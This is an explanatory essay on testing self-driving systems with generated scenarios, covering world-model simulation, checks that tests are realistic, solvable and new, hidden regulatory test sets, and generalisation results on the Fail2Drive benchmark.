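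The truck is probably a more useful test than the elephant, which attracted the most attention. The elephant mainly tests whether the car detects a large obstacle and keeps its distance. The truck is a familiar object in a misleading position, because a truck facing the car is normally coming towards it. A system that predicts a vehicle's movement from the direction it faces could wait for the stationary truck to pass, or swerve to avoid it. Situations like this are also far more common than escaped elephants.

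### What Waymo demonstrated and what it measured

Waymo's clips show that the model can generate convincing images of these scenes, along with matching lidar data. In one, the simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then switches smoothly to generated images. Waymo also describes a more efficient version for longer scenes, and claims a "dramatic reduction in compute" without giving a figure.

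The announcement gives no measurements of accuracy either. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. A useful measurement would compare the car's behaviour in a real scene with its behaviour in a generated copy, or compare generated lidar readings with real ones for an object that was not in the model's training data.

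Six months later, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) described the company's use of closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react to the Waymo car. An automated "Critic" looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. This partly solves the problem of volume, since people could never watch that much video. But the post does not report how many faults the generated scenes revealed, or how many of those faults also occurred on the road.

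Waymo presented its simulated flood in February, but in April one of its cars detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. In July, the Chinese trade column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (DoNews, 2026) discussed Waymo's recalls over flood water and closed freeway lanes. It argued that the recalls do not prove a defect in the world model, and that developers should concentrate on quickly turning each failure on the road into new tests.

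That seems fair, because outsiders don't know whether Waymo had simulated a flooded through road, or whether the car passed such a test. But testing for floods takes more than generating one. Somebody also has to decide how deep is too deep, simulate many depths and speeds, and check that the car's simulated response depends on the depth.

### Evidence from other developers

NVIDIA has published more measurements than Waymo. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, researchers ran four driving systems through 501 scenes, once in the OmniDreams simulator and once in an older one that reconstructs recorded scenes. The four systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by their rate of collisions and road departures. The researchers conclude that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world when comparing systems.

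The evidence shows only that the generated images are good enough for ordinary driving near a recorded path. Three of the four systems were the same software with four, two and one cameras, so most of the ranking was easy to get right. The comparison was with another simulator, and incidents counted only while the car was within four metres of its recorded route. The test included no unusual objects.

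To add unusual objects, the researchers edited them into the first image and let the model continue. This often produced visual errors and inconsistent movement, because the added object had no box in the drawing. They then trained another version with some of the boxes for moving road users removed at random, so that it had to infer movement from the images. The paper's pictures show plausible movement after this change, but it includes no measurements of the improvement. A simulator that detects collisions by checking whether boxes overlap will also miss any collision with an object that has no box.

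Other companies are taking a similar route, including the British developer Wayve, which has announced its own world model, according to TTNews.

Another method is to add only the hazard to a real recording. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) pasted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into more than 4,000 real scenes, in the self-driving car's path and between half a second and two seconds ahead. Everything except the object and its shadow stayed the same, so any change in the planned path must be a response to the object. In a fully generated scene, a strange reaction might instead be a response to a flaw elsewhere in the image.

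Six recent driving models reacted weakly. Even in the best result, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe when it had two seconds before reaching a standing pedestrian. The two Alpamayo models often mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning but failed to act on it. Excluding cases where even hard braking would have been too late made little difference to the results.

Developers can therefore find serious faults in these research models without inventing hazards as unusual as an elephant. The study is limited because it tested only ordinary objects and scored four-second plans without letting the car carry them out. It does show that training on edited scenes can help fix the faults. After a short period of this training, one of the six models braked much more reliably, including for objects it had not trained on and in fully real scenes, with almost no loss in normal driving.

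### Can a model of recorded video produce anything new?

A world model learns from what people have filmed, so it may only rearrange the familiar, and it has the least data about the rare events that engineers want it to generate. NVIDIA found visual errors with unusual objects, which is consistent with this objection. A scene can also look right but be physically wrong, and a car that trains or passes tests in it may do badly on the road.

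A broadly pretrained model learns from much more than one fleet's logs. Waymo's cars have probably never met a tornado, but people have filmed many, along with elephants, floods and tents blowing away. These scenes are new relative to the company's own recordings. A model can also create new scenes by rearranging familiar parts, such as a truck facing the wrong way. Broad pretraining is therefore a good answer to the claim that such a model cannot go beyond its developer's experience.

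Video is a weaker answer to the worry about physics, because it shows how things look and move but leaves out much of what determines whether they are dangerous. Brown water 20 centimetres deep, for example, looks much the same as brown water 80 centimetres deep. The model's lidar readings are a particular concern, because Waymo has presumably never scanned an elephant on the road and the model has to extrapolate from scans of other things. Thin, wet, flapping canvas may be harder still, as some of the laser light could pass through gaps or scatter. Waymo's cars also use radar, which the announcement of the world model does not mention.

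Such errors can hide a fault in the system or introduce one. If the generated canvas reflects lidar like a wall, the shuttle will stop in simulation but may not stop on the road. If a generated flood behaves like a puddle, engineers may train the car to drive through it.

Training a model to generate realistic video also doesn't ensure that it can choose the right action. Two of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, DriveWAM and SimWAM, were developed from video generators of this kind. When a pedestrian appeared in their path, their share of safe plans rose by at most about two percentage points.

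Prompting a model for a scene also doesn't reveal how likely that scene is. An engineer can generate a thousand scenes of a marquee on a road without learning how often one lands there. These scenes can therefore extend the list of hazards to test, but they cannot provide the p(x) that importance sampling needs.

If an engineer asked a current world model for a marquee lying across a lane in a gale, it would probably generate realistic canvas. If the shuttle then drove over the canvas, the next frames would show either a smooth crossing or a jolt, depending on which was more plausible according to the model, because neither the prompt nor the images would specify whether there was a pole underneath.

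## Checking that generated tests are realistic, solvable and new

A generated scene of a marquee on the road is not yet a useful test. If the world model makes the canvas bounce like rubber, a crash may only show that the shuttle cannot handle bouncing canvas. If a pole lands just in front of the shuttle, any vehicle would hit it. A generated test has to meet four separate demands:

| Demand | A test meets it if | Example that fails |
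|---|---|---|
| Realistic | the events could happen on the road much as simulated | a parked car slides sideways into the lane 30 metres ahead |
| Dangerous | a plausible wrong response would cause harm | the marquee comes to rest on the grass beside the road |
| Solvable | a competent driver or controller could avoid the harm | a tent pole lands one metre in front of the shuttle at 40 km/h |
| New | the reference set contains nothing similar | a dustbin stands 20 cm from where the catalogue already has one |

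Each example meets the other three demands, so engineers have to check every demand separately.

### Why the demands conflict

In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) show what happens when a generator is allowed to choose less likely behaviour. Their network learned from recorded traffic to predict which of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate another car will choose next. Twice a second, the generator picks from the most likely of these moves the one that brings that car closest to the tested car without making a collision inevitable. The researchers first replayed the tested car's recorded path, without letting it react, and counted collisions. They then let a learned planner drive the car and counted how often it got through safely.

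| Likeliest moves considered | Collisions without a reaction | Scenes the planner solved | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

The last column would be zero if the generated cars drove at the same mix of speeds as the recorded ones. With only ten moves to choose from, the other car behaves naturally but is seldom dangerous. Going from 20 moves to 50 adds few collisions and makes the speeds much less natural.

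The most dangerous scenes are often the hardest to survive. An earlier generator, ADV-BMT, caused collisions in 91.5% of the same scenes, which would rank it first by collisions alone, but the planner solved only 32.4%. If both percentages refer to all the scenes, between 24% and 32% of ADV-BMT's scenes were both dangerous and solvable, compared with 63% to 76% of SaFeR's at its standard setting of 20 moves.

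Realism also conflicts with novelty if "realistic" means "likely". A generator limited to the most likely moves of recorded drivers will rarely produce a manoeuvre that those drivers never made. It would probably leave out the Californian traffic break, although police officers routinely perform it.

### Likelihood and physical limits

A low likelihood can mean that an event is impossible or merely that it is missing from the recordings, so it is better to have a person review the test than to delete it automatically.

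Physical limits are less tied to past behaviour. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows another vehicle to brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s². If every candidate movement breaks these limits, the system runs the least bad one and records the violation, so users have to check the records before trusting a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits at 7 m/s² for braking and 3 m/s² sideways, which would rule out a 3.5 m/s² swerve that *CrashDojo* allows. Both sets of limits exclude an emergency stop at 9 m/s², which a good car can manage on a dry road.

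Such limits still catch gross errors. Under the limits Xiao and colleagues set, their generated cars moved infeasibly in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13% to 73% for three other generators. But these limits are for cars, and a marquee would need limits based on the weight of wet canvas and the force of the wind.

### Comparing synthetic and real collisions

Researchers can check whether generated tests are realistic by comparing them with real crashes. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) compared 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a public set of simulated tests of the Apollo driving system, with 282 collisions that companies reported to California's DMV while their cars were in autonomous mode. They compared the two sets on the five attributes they could extract from both: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision.

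| Share of collisions | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49.2% | 5.0% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| Rear-end | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| With a pedestrian | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| With unusual road conditions | 0% | 3.2% |

The simulated set contains far too much rain because its makers tested sunny and rainy weather about equally often. It has no roadworks, holes or obstructions, partly because the simulator did not support many of them. The real figures are also biased, because they depend on where and when companies chose to test. For example, a company that keeps its cars in the depot when it rains will record few crashes in the rain.

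Song and colleagues also measured how far each simulated collision was from the real ones, and by this measure all the simulated collisions were similar to real ones. After removing repeats, they found that 17 of the 24 simulated combinations of attributes exactly matched one of the 40 real combinations. A generated set can therefore contain crashes that each resemble real ones but occur in unrealistic proportions.

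The proportions matter for estimating a crash rate, but a search for faults may work better if it ignores them, because a test set that copied the Californian records would contain only one pedestrian collision in 282. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a set of more than 4,000 generated crashes and near-crashes that broadly follows the mix of types in real crash data. Such a set is a sensible sample of known dangers, but by design it stays close to crashes that human drivers already have.

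### Whether a failure recurs outside the simulator

A more direct check is to repeat the failure somewhere else. This tests whether one particular failure is real, whereas Zhao and colleagues compare total failure rates in simulation and on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not occur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when a simulator misses a real failure.

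*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports both errors in tests with a small-scale car. The tests used two driving systems, an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar.

| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
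| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures in simulation or reality. Its real failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The researchers also drove the real car with virtual elements blended into its real sensor data, which reproduced the real number of failures in all three cases. The samples are small, but the errors are too large for chance alone to explain.

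*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes track runs in which a full-size car repeated two tests that the Apollo system had failed in simulation. Five of the eight runs were unsafe. In one, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and hit the pedestrian. With so few runs, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. Of the runs based on tests that Apollo had passed in simulation, even if only narrowly, 93.3% were safe on the track. In one of these, the car came within 1.94 metres of a collision, while the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres.

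Repeating a test in a second simulator is a cheaper check than running it on a track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping software failed. When they searched with one simulator, 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. When they searched with two simulators at once and favoured roads on which the two agreed, the share rose to 70%. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than a track test, because all of them may leave out the same thing, such as the way thin canvas scatters laser light.

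Engineers can also look for matching events in recorded data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn a simulated failure into a query, find real recordings that match it, and check whether the system also fails on the real sensor data. This can reveal that a perception failure occurs only in simulation, without engineers having to stage the scene. The method is least useful for tests of the most novel situations, because a fleet that has never encountered a marquee, for example, has no recordings of one.

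Most studies of realism do not report safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception and only 34 reported safety outcomes. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, practitioners explained that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. A developer should therefore state which part of the system a simulated test is meant to evaluate.

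### Checking that a test is solvable

The simplest check of solvability is to let an expert controller drive the same scene. If it avoids harm, the test is solvable, at least in that simulator and with the information the controller had. A controller given every object's exact position may solve a scene that a car relying on cameras could not.

A test may be solvable even if the controller crashes, because another controller might avoid the crash. Jing and colleagues likewise point out that one controller's crash doesn't show that the crash was inevitable. Cui and colleagues infer from ADV-BMT's low score that most of its collisions were unavoidable, but the score shows only that one planner failed to avoid them.

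Reachable-set analysis tries to cover every possible way of driving. For a situation s, it calculates

V(s) = min over ways of driving [ max over time of h ]

where h is negative while the vehicles are safely apart and positive when they are too close. Cui and colleagues set h to −1 if the gap is more than 0.3 metres and to 16 otherwise. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving keeps the gap large enough throughout. An exact calculation is impractical in busy traffic, so they trained a network on 300,000 simulated interactions to estimate V. When they removed this check from their generator, the share of scenes the planner solved fell from 86.5% to 52.7%, which is good evidence that the check works. It may look slightly better than it is, because the same planner had driven in some of the training interactions.

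A test can also be physically solvable but too hard for any person. Xiao and colleagues therefore use models of a careful and competent human driver, including one from UN Regulation No. 157, a rule on automated lane keeping. They keep the other car's path fixed, replace the tested system with the model driver, and rerun the encounter. If the tested system crashed and the model driver does not, they attribute the crash to the system.

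The UN model avoided 88.7% of the collisions that Xiao and colleagues generated, a Japanese model 79.7%, and a third model, based on formal safety distances, 97.1%. All three avoided 73.8%, and none avoided 2.2%. For the other 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which model the assessor chooses. The UN model drives along the recorded path and can only brake, so it can't avoid a crash that only a swerve would have prevented. This probably explains part of the drop in its avoidance rate to 57.5% at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles, and write that pedestrians and cyclists would need different rules.

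Whether an accident can be avoided depends as much on when the driver starts to act as on the driver. According to *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of the accidents in one generated set by acting about two seconds before the collision. The share would presumably have been much smaller if the system had acted only half a second before.

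### Distance from the catalogue

To check novelty, engineers describe each scenario by a list of features and measure the distance to the nearest one in the catalogue. A common formula for the distance between a test x and a catalogue entry r is

d(x, r) = √( Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ)² )

where xᵢ and rᵢ are the values of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The formula is easy to apply, but the answer depends almost entirely on which features go into it.

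Song and colleagues, for example, compared simulated collisions with real ones from Californian records. They recorded each attribute as a row of zeros with a single 1, so two crashes that differ in one attribute are √2, or about 1.41, apart. They then compressed the data and, in one comparison, counted a simulated crash as similar if a real one lay within 1.40. Roughly speaking, a difference in one attribute was not enough to make a crash new. Simulated pedestrian collisions in the rain counted as similar even though the real records contained none, perhaps because another kind of rainy collision matched them on everything except the type. Far fewer crashes would have matched if the attributes had included speeds, positions and manoeuvres.

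Comparing tests on every possible feature makes almost every test look new. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, started with 61 features of 28,946 simulated tests. They removed features that duplicated others or had little connection with whether a test was safe, then used the rest to plot the tests on a two-dimensional map. Empty regions of the map show where engineers should add tests.

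This is a practical way to find untested combinations of known features. But it can link a feature to danger only if that feature varied in past tests. If every object in the catalogue was rigid, "moves in the wind" will not appear on the map, and a marquee will be grouped with ordinary obstacles. Measuring novelty separately for appearance, movement and the response required would reduce this risk. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume would then count as new in appearance, and Koopman's road worker with a stop sign as new mainly in the response required.

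Checking whether a test situation is new relative to a company's private training data is harder, because an assessor who asks the company to search its recordings for loose marquees, for example, reveals what the test contains.

### A pedestrian 10 metres ahead

A generator might produce a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The scene is realistic. Without braking, the car arrives in 0.72 seconds, which is long enough for a person walking at 5 km/h to cover one metre and move from the edge of the van into the car's path.

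At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car braking at the EU rule's 6 m/s² travels v²/(2β) = 16.1 metres before it stops. The delay before the brakes take full effect adds about 3.5 metres, bringing the total to 19.5. Even at 10 m/s², near the limit for good tyres on a dry road, the total would be 13.1 metres. Braking alone therefore cannot prevent the collision. With the EU values, the car would still be travelling at about 39 km/h when it reached the pedestrian, so the scene is dangerous. A human driver who took a second to react would not have begun to brake before the collision.

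Steering might help. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car could move about a metre in 0.72 seconds if the steering took effect instantly. That might be enough to miss someone who had barely entered its path, provided the next lane was empty. In most versions of the scene, though, a test that begins when the pedestrian appears is unsolvable.

An automatic check could easily miss this. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) proposes a simple rule as a rough proxy. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of space to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres of clear road ahead. At 50 km/h the required distance is 16.3 metres. Ten metres is too short, but two seconds before the impact the car was about 28 metres away and the road was clear. The collision would therefore count as avoidable if the rule were applied literally, although the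 driver had no pedestrian to brake for at that moment. A reachable-set calculation can give the same wrong result if it assumes that the driver knows about the person behind the van.

Engineers can repair the test by starting it earlier. A careful driver approaching a row of parked vans outside a school will slow down before anyone appears. With the EU's braking values, a car travelling at 34 km/h or less could stop within 10 metres. A human driver with the same brakes and a one-second reaction time could do so only at about 23 km/h or less. The earlier start lets the test measure whether the system anticipates hidden pedestrians, and the pass mark depends on how much caution the assessor expects.

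The original version can still measure how well the car reduces harm. Slowing from 50 km/h to 39 before hitting the pedestrian removes about 40% of the car's kinetic energy. But the assessor should score the test by impact speed and not count the result as a failure to avoid a collision.

Neither version is very new, since the EU's tests already include a crossing pedestrian. The repaired test belongs in the ordinary catalogue, where it may well find faults, but passing it would be little evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar situations.

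### A continuous supply of new tests

Any new test becomes familiar once developers have studied it, so an assessor keeps needing new ones. If a shuttle operator reports the marquee, for example, the assessor generates several hundred variants with different winds, light, speeds and fabrics, with or without a pole under the canvas. Quick checks come first, since most variants will fail at least one. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) uses this order for generated collisions, applying simple rules on lanes and traffic before checking that the crash was avoidable. People then review the variants that pass, particularly those that a likelihood score would have rejected.

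Next, the assessor removes near-duplicates and runs each remaining test once on each system, without showing it to the developers beforehand. After a failure, engineers have to find out whether perception, prediction, planning or the simulator caused it. They should also group failures by cause, since many may come from the same fault.

The assessor then releases the used test into a regression set, the collection of old tests that every later software version must still pass, and replaces it with a new hidden test. The released test is no longer new to the system, but it can catch a fault like the one Waymo's update introduced around school buses. Song and colleagues similarly recommend using simulation to identify possible new kinds of collision, checking them in field tests, and using the results to correct the simulator.

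### Who holds the hidden tests, and how they leak

The holder of the hidden tests should be independent of the companies it tests, such as an approval authority or a laboratory that does not also sell them scenarios. It could then pool surprising situations from several fleets and use those reported by one company to test the others. It would have to record which company reported each situation, because that company has already seen it.

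Running a test on a track reveals it to the company, because the vehicle's cameras record it. In simulation, the assessor can run the company's software on its own computers and return only a score, but the company has to hand over the software.

Scores also reveal information about the hidden tests. Suppose a system passes 90% of all possible tests of some kind, and the hidden set holds 200 of them. Its score will typically vary by about 2 percentage points by chance. If the company submits 20 equally good versions whose results vary independently, and keeps the best, that version will score about 94% on average, even though the system is no better and nobody has seen the tests. If the assessor also reveals which tests each version failed, developers can adjust the software to those cases much faster. Limiting the number of submissions slows this down, and using each test only once prevents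 it.

### Comparing scores when the tests change

If the tests change every year, a lower score may mean a worse system or a harder set. Repeating some tests each year would allow a direct comparison, but those tests would leak. The assessor can instead run a few old driving systems, with their software unchanged, on every new set.

Suppose one of these reference systems passes 70% of last year's tests and 60% of this year's. Its odds of passing fell from 2.33 (70:30) to 1.5 (60:40), a factor of 0.64. A company's system that scored 85% last year had odds of 5.67. Multiplying by 0.64 gives 3.64, so the system should score about 78% this year if it hasn't changed. A score of 80% would be slightly better than expected, but with 200 tests the difference could easily be due to chance. Subtracting ten points instead would have predicted 75% and made the improvement look much larger.

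The calculation assumes that the new tests are harder for every system by the same factor. If this year's set contains many loose fabrics and the reference system is poor at those, the correction will be too generous. Using several reference systems with different designs would reduce the error, and the differences between their corrections would show how uncertain the comparison is.

### What regulators do now

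Regulators already have parts of this cycle in place. An EU approval authority may add its own scenarios, so it could test how a shuttle handles a marquee that the manufacturer did not expect. Manufacturers also have to report incidents, which give the authority a source of unexpected situations.

The EU rule does not require the authority to keep a hidden set of tests, retire tests after use or calibrate each year's tests against the previous year's. No regulator or assessor appears to have announced that it runs the full cycle. An authority could begin under its existing powers by adding a few unannounced scenarios, based on recent incident reports, to each approval and publishing them afterwards.

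## Measuring how well a system generalises

Suppose a driving system passes 80% of an assessor's hidden tests. The assessor doesn't know how well the system generalises, because it might have failed some of the other 20% even if nothing unusual had been on the road. To measure generalisation, the assessor has to find out how much worse the system performs because a situation is new.

### High scores and memory

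Researchers do most closed-loop testing of end-to-end driving in the CARLA simulator. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) criticises the usual CARLA benchmarks for testing models on the same scenarios they trained on, with the same small stock of vehicles, cones and signs. Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark, tests models on 220 short routes that are new to them, but the routes cover 44 types of scenario, such as cut-ins and roadworks, that the models have already met in training.

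A model may have passed roadworks hundreds of times in training, always with the same warning sign in front. It could have learned to steer round whatever blocks the lane, or to change lanes when that sign appears. Both produce the same driving and the same high score. The second is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Only a test that separates the cue from the reason, such as roadworks without the sign, can show which behaviour the model learned.

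### Matched pairs

The generalisation gap is the share of its familiar performance that a system loses on unfamiliar tests:

gap = (F − U) / F

where F is the score on familiar tests and U the score on unfamiliar ones. A shuttle that completes 90% of familiar routes and 72% of unfamiliar ones has a gap of 18/90, or 20%.

The formula is only meaningful if the two sets of tests are otherwise alike. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a test of whether models can identify which driving actions a scene allows, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 40.0% of questions correctly on ordinary driving data and 83.0% on rare situations. The formula would give a gap of −108%. This probably reflects a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions rather than the model being twice as good at handling rare situations.

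Matched pairs avoid this problem. The tester runs the shuttle twice on the same stretch of road, with the same starting positions, traffic and destination, and changes one thing. For example, the shuttle's lane is blocked by a dustbin in one run and a collapsed marquee in the other. If the shuttle reliably gets past the dustbin but not the marquee, the difference between the objects must be the cause. The tester has to repeat both runs, because random variation in the simulator can also change the outcome.

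### The Fail2Drive benchmark

Fail2Drive consists of 200 routes in CARLA, averaging 219 metres, in 100 matched pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar route. The unfamiliar routes contain 17 new classes of scenario. To build them, Gerstenecker and colleagues added objects that the standard simulator lacks, including 17 animals, damaged stop signs and large walls with pictures on them. Developers may not train on these scenarios, but they may start from models already trained on large general collections of images and text.

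The experiment covered seven learned models, and each model's results are averaged over three random seeds. A route counts as a success if the car reaches its destination in time without an infraction.

| Model | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
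| Orion | six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | true object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

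SimLingo's gap is (79.3 − 55.0) / 79.3, or 30.6%. The average gap for the seven learned models is 22.8%, which Gerstenecker and colleagues report as the drop in success rate. This figure averages the models' relative losses; the average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

PDMLite-F2D, in the last row, is a rule-based program that the researchers extended to cover the new scenarios. Its result of 95.3% shows that nearly all the unfamiliar routes are solvable, at least for a driver who knows exactly where everything is. It doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better than learned models, because the people who wrote the rules knew what the tests would contain.

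Later models have scored higher without closing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for BridgeDrive, which uses a camera and lidar. BridgeDrive succeeded on 95.0% of familiar routes and 75.0% of unfamiliar ones. It did far better than TransFuser++ on the unfamiliar routes, but its relative gap of 21.1% is almost the same. TFv6, another recent model with lidar, fell from 93.3% to 70.7%.

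### Where the models failed

For a closer look, Gerstenecker and colleagues concentrated on the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. Averaged over the four models, the results by category were:

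| Category | Example | Combined score on unfamiliar routes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring distractions | roadworks beside the road | 86 | 4% |
| Slowing or stopping | an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 76 | 7% |
| Steering round something | an obstacle the model has never met | 41 | 34% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | waiting at a blocked road | 39 | 54% |

The models did fairly well when only the appearance of the scene had changed and a familiar response was still right. When animals replaced pedestrians, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to draw its detection box round an animal's legs, as if it had detected a person. The models had learned a category broader than CARLA's pedestrians but narrower than all living things that cross the road.

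The roadworks tests are the clearest evidence of shortcuts. TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was removed. PlanT, which relied on a different cue, scored 100 on the standard roadworks and 0 when the cones were gone and only the large sign remained, although it received the sign's true position. The lane was still blocked in both altered tests. PlanT also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because CARLA places cones in similar positions.

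Unfamiliar kinds of obstacles caused failures in all four models, even when the obstacles were large and in plain view. TransFuser++ did best, with a combined score of 23, and the others scored about 12. In one run, TransFuser++ did not report an obstacle that was obvious in the lidar data. Many of these obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar style of graphics is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. These results suggest that the shuttle could also fail when it meets a marquee, which is this kind of obstacle.

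Some of the worst results came from roads that were completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales. The car only had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. PlanT's combined score fell by 69.5%, and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one case TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, so better perception would not have helped.

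In another class of scenario, a large wall blocked the road. It usually had a photograph of a road on it, though one version showed plain bricks. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and even identified a car there. The photograph can't explain every failure, because PlanT works from a list of objects rather than images, and TransFuser++ had lidar readings of a flat surface. SimLingo did react to one wall, but it tried to change lanes to get round it and crashed.

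A group of pedestrians walking along the lane was almost as difficult. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit a pedestrian in 87% of runs. It often slowed down, but its written commentary described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it came too close when the pedestrians paused. It had learned to follow vehicles but did not apply this to people on foot.

The large gap for unfamiliar behaviour may partly reflect how difficult the hazards were, not just their novelty. The blocked roads, walls and walking pedestrians had no equivalent in CARLA's standard scenarios, so the familiar route in each of these pairs was an empty road. Comparing the two routes shows that the hazard caused the failure, but not how much of the failure was due to novelty. A model might do badly at waiting behind a hay bale even after plenty of practice. The animal and roadworks pairs measure generalisation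 better, because both routes in each pair require roughly the same manoeuvre.

Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that CARLA is only partly realistic and don't claim that their results transfer to real vehicles. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. It may not even be necessary. In the small-scale car experiments described earlier, an end-to-end network failed its obstacle runs only in simulation, so a system trained on real images might fail in CARLA because of the graphics. This objection is weaker for the seven models here, which did well in CARLA until something changed.

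### Reporting more than the gap

A small drop in performance on unfamiliar routes doesn't mean that a model handles them well. Orion had the smallest drop of the seven models, losing 11.5% of its success rate, while PlanT lost 31.8%. But PlanT still succeeded on 58% of unfamiliar routes, compared with 46% for Orion. Orion's success rate had less room to fall because it had already failed almost half of the familiar routes. Low starting scores can also make small gains look large. On the routes that required steering round something, UniAD's combined score rose by 84% when the obstacles were unfamiliar, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

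Measuring how well a system generalises requires its scores on both familiar and unfamiliar situations. Two driving systems may both succeed on 60% of unfamiliar routes, while one succeeds on 62% of familiar routes and the other on 95%. The first needs to improve its basic driving, while the second has learned to drive but depends on familiar conditions.

Neither number measures how bad the failures were. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs when snow or stickers partly covered the signs. It usually still recognised the sign but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises but which would rarely hurt anyone. In *TrajWAM* (2026), a driving model failed 54 of 220 routes. Only 13 of these failures involved a collision with another vehicle, while 21 involved leaving the planned route and 12 involved running out of time. Some routes involved more than one of these.

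The driving score penalises infractions, but it can still rate an unsafe drive above a safe one. Suppose a van blocks the road 40% of the way along a route, and a collision multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that scrapes past the van and finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops safely and waits until time runs out scores 40. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) criticises the driving score over a similar case, in which an agent forces its way past. A test report should therefore list collisions separately, with the impact speed and whom or what the car hit.

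The last thing to report is uncertainty. *TrajWAM* does this with the Wilson interval, a range for a success rate p measured on n routes:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The model passed 166 of 220 routes, or 75.5%, which gives an interval of 69.4% to 80.7%. A rival that scored 78% on the same number of routes could easily be no better.

Fail2Drive has only 100 unfamiliar routes. If each counts once, SimLingo's result of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 64%. Running every route with three seeds narrows this somewhat, but not as much as adding 200 new routes would, because a model that fails a route once will often fail it again. PlanT's 12-point lead over Orion is therefore likely to be real, but not certain.

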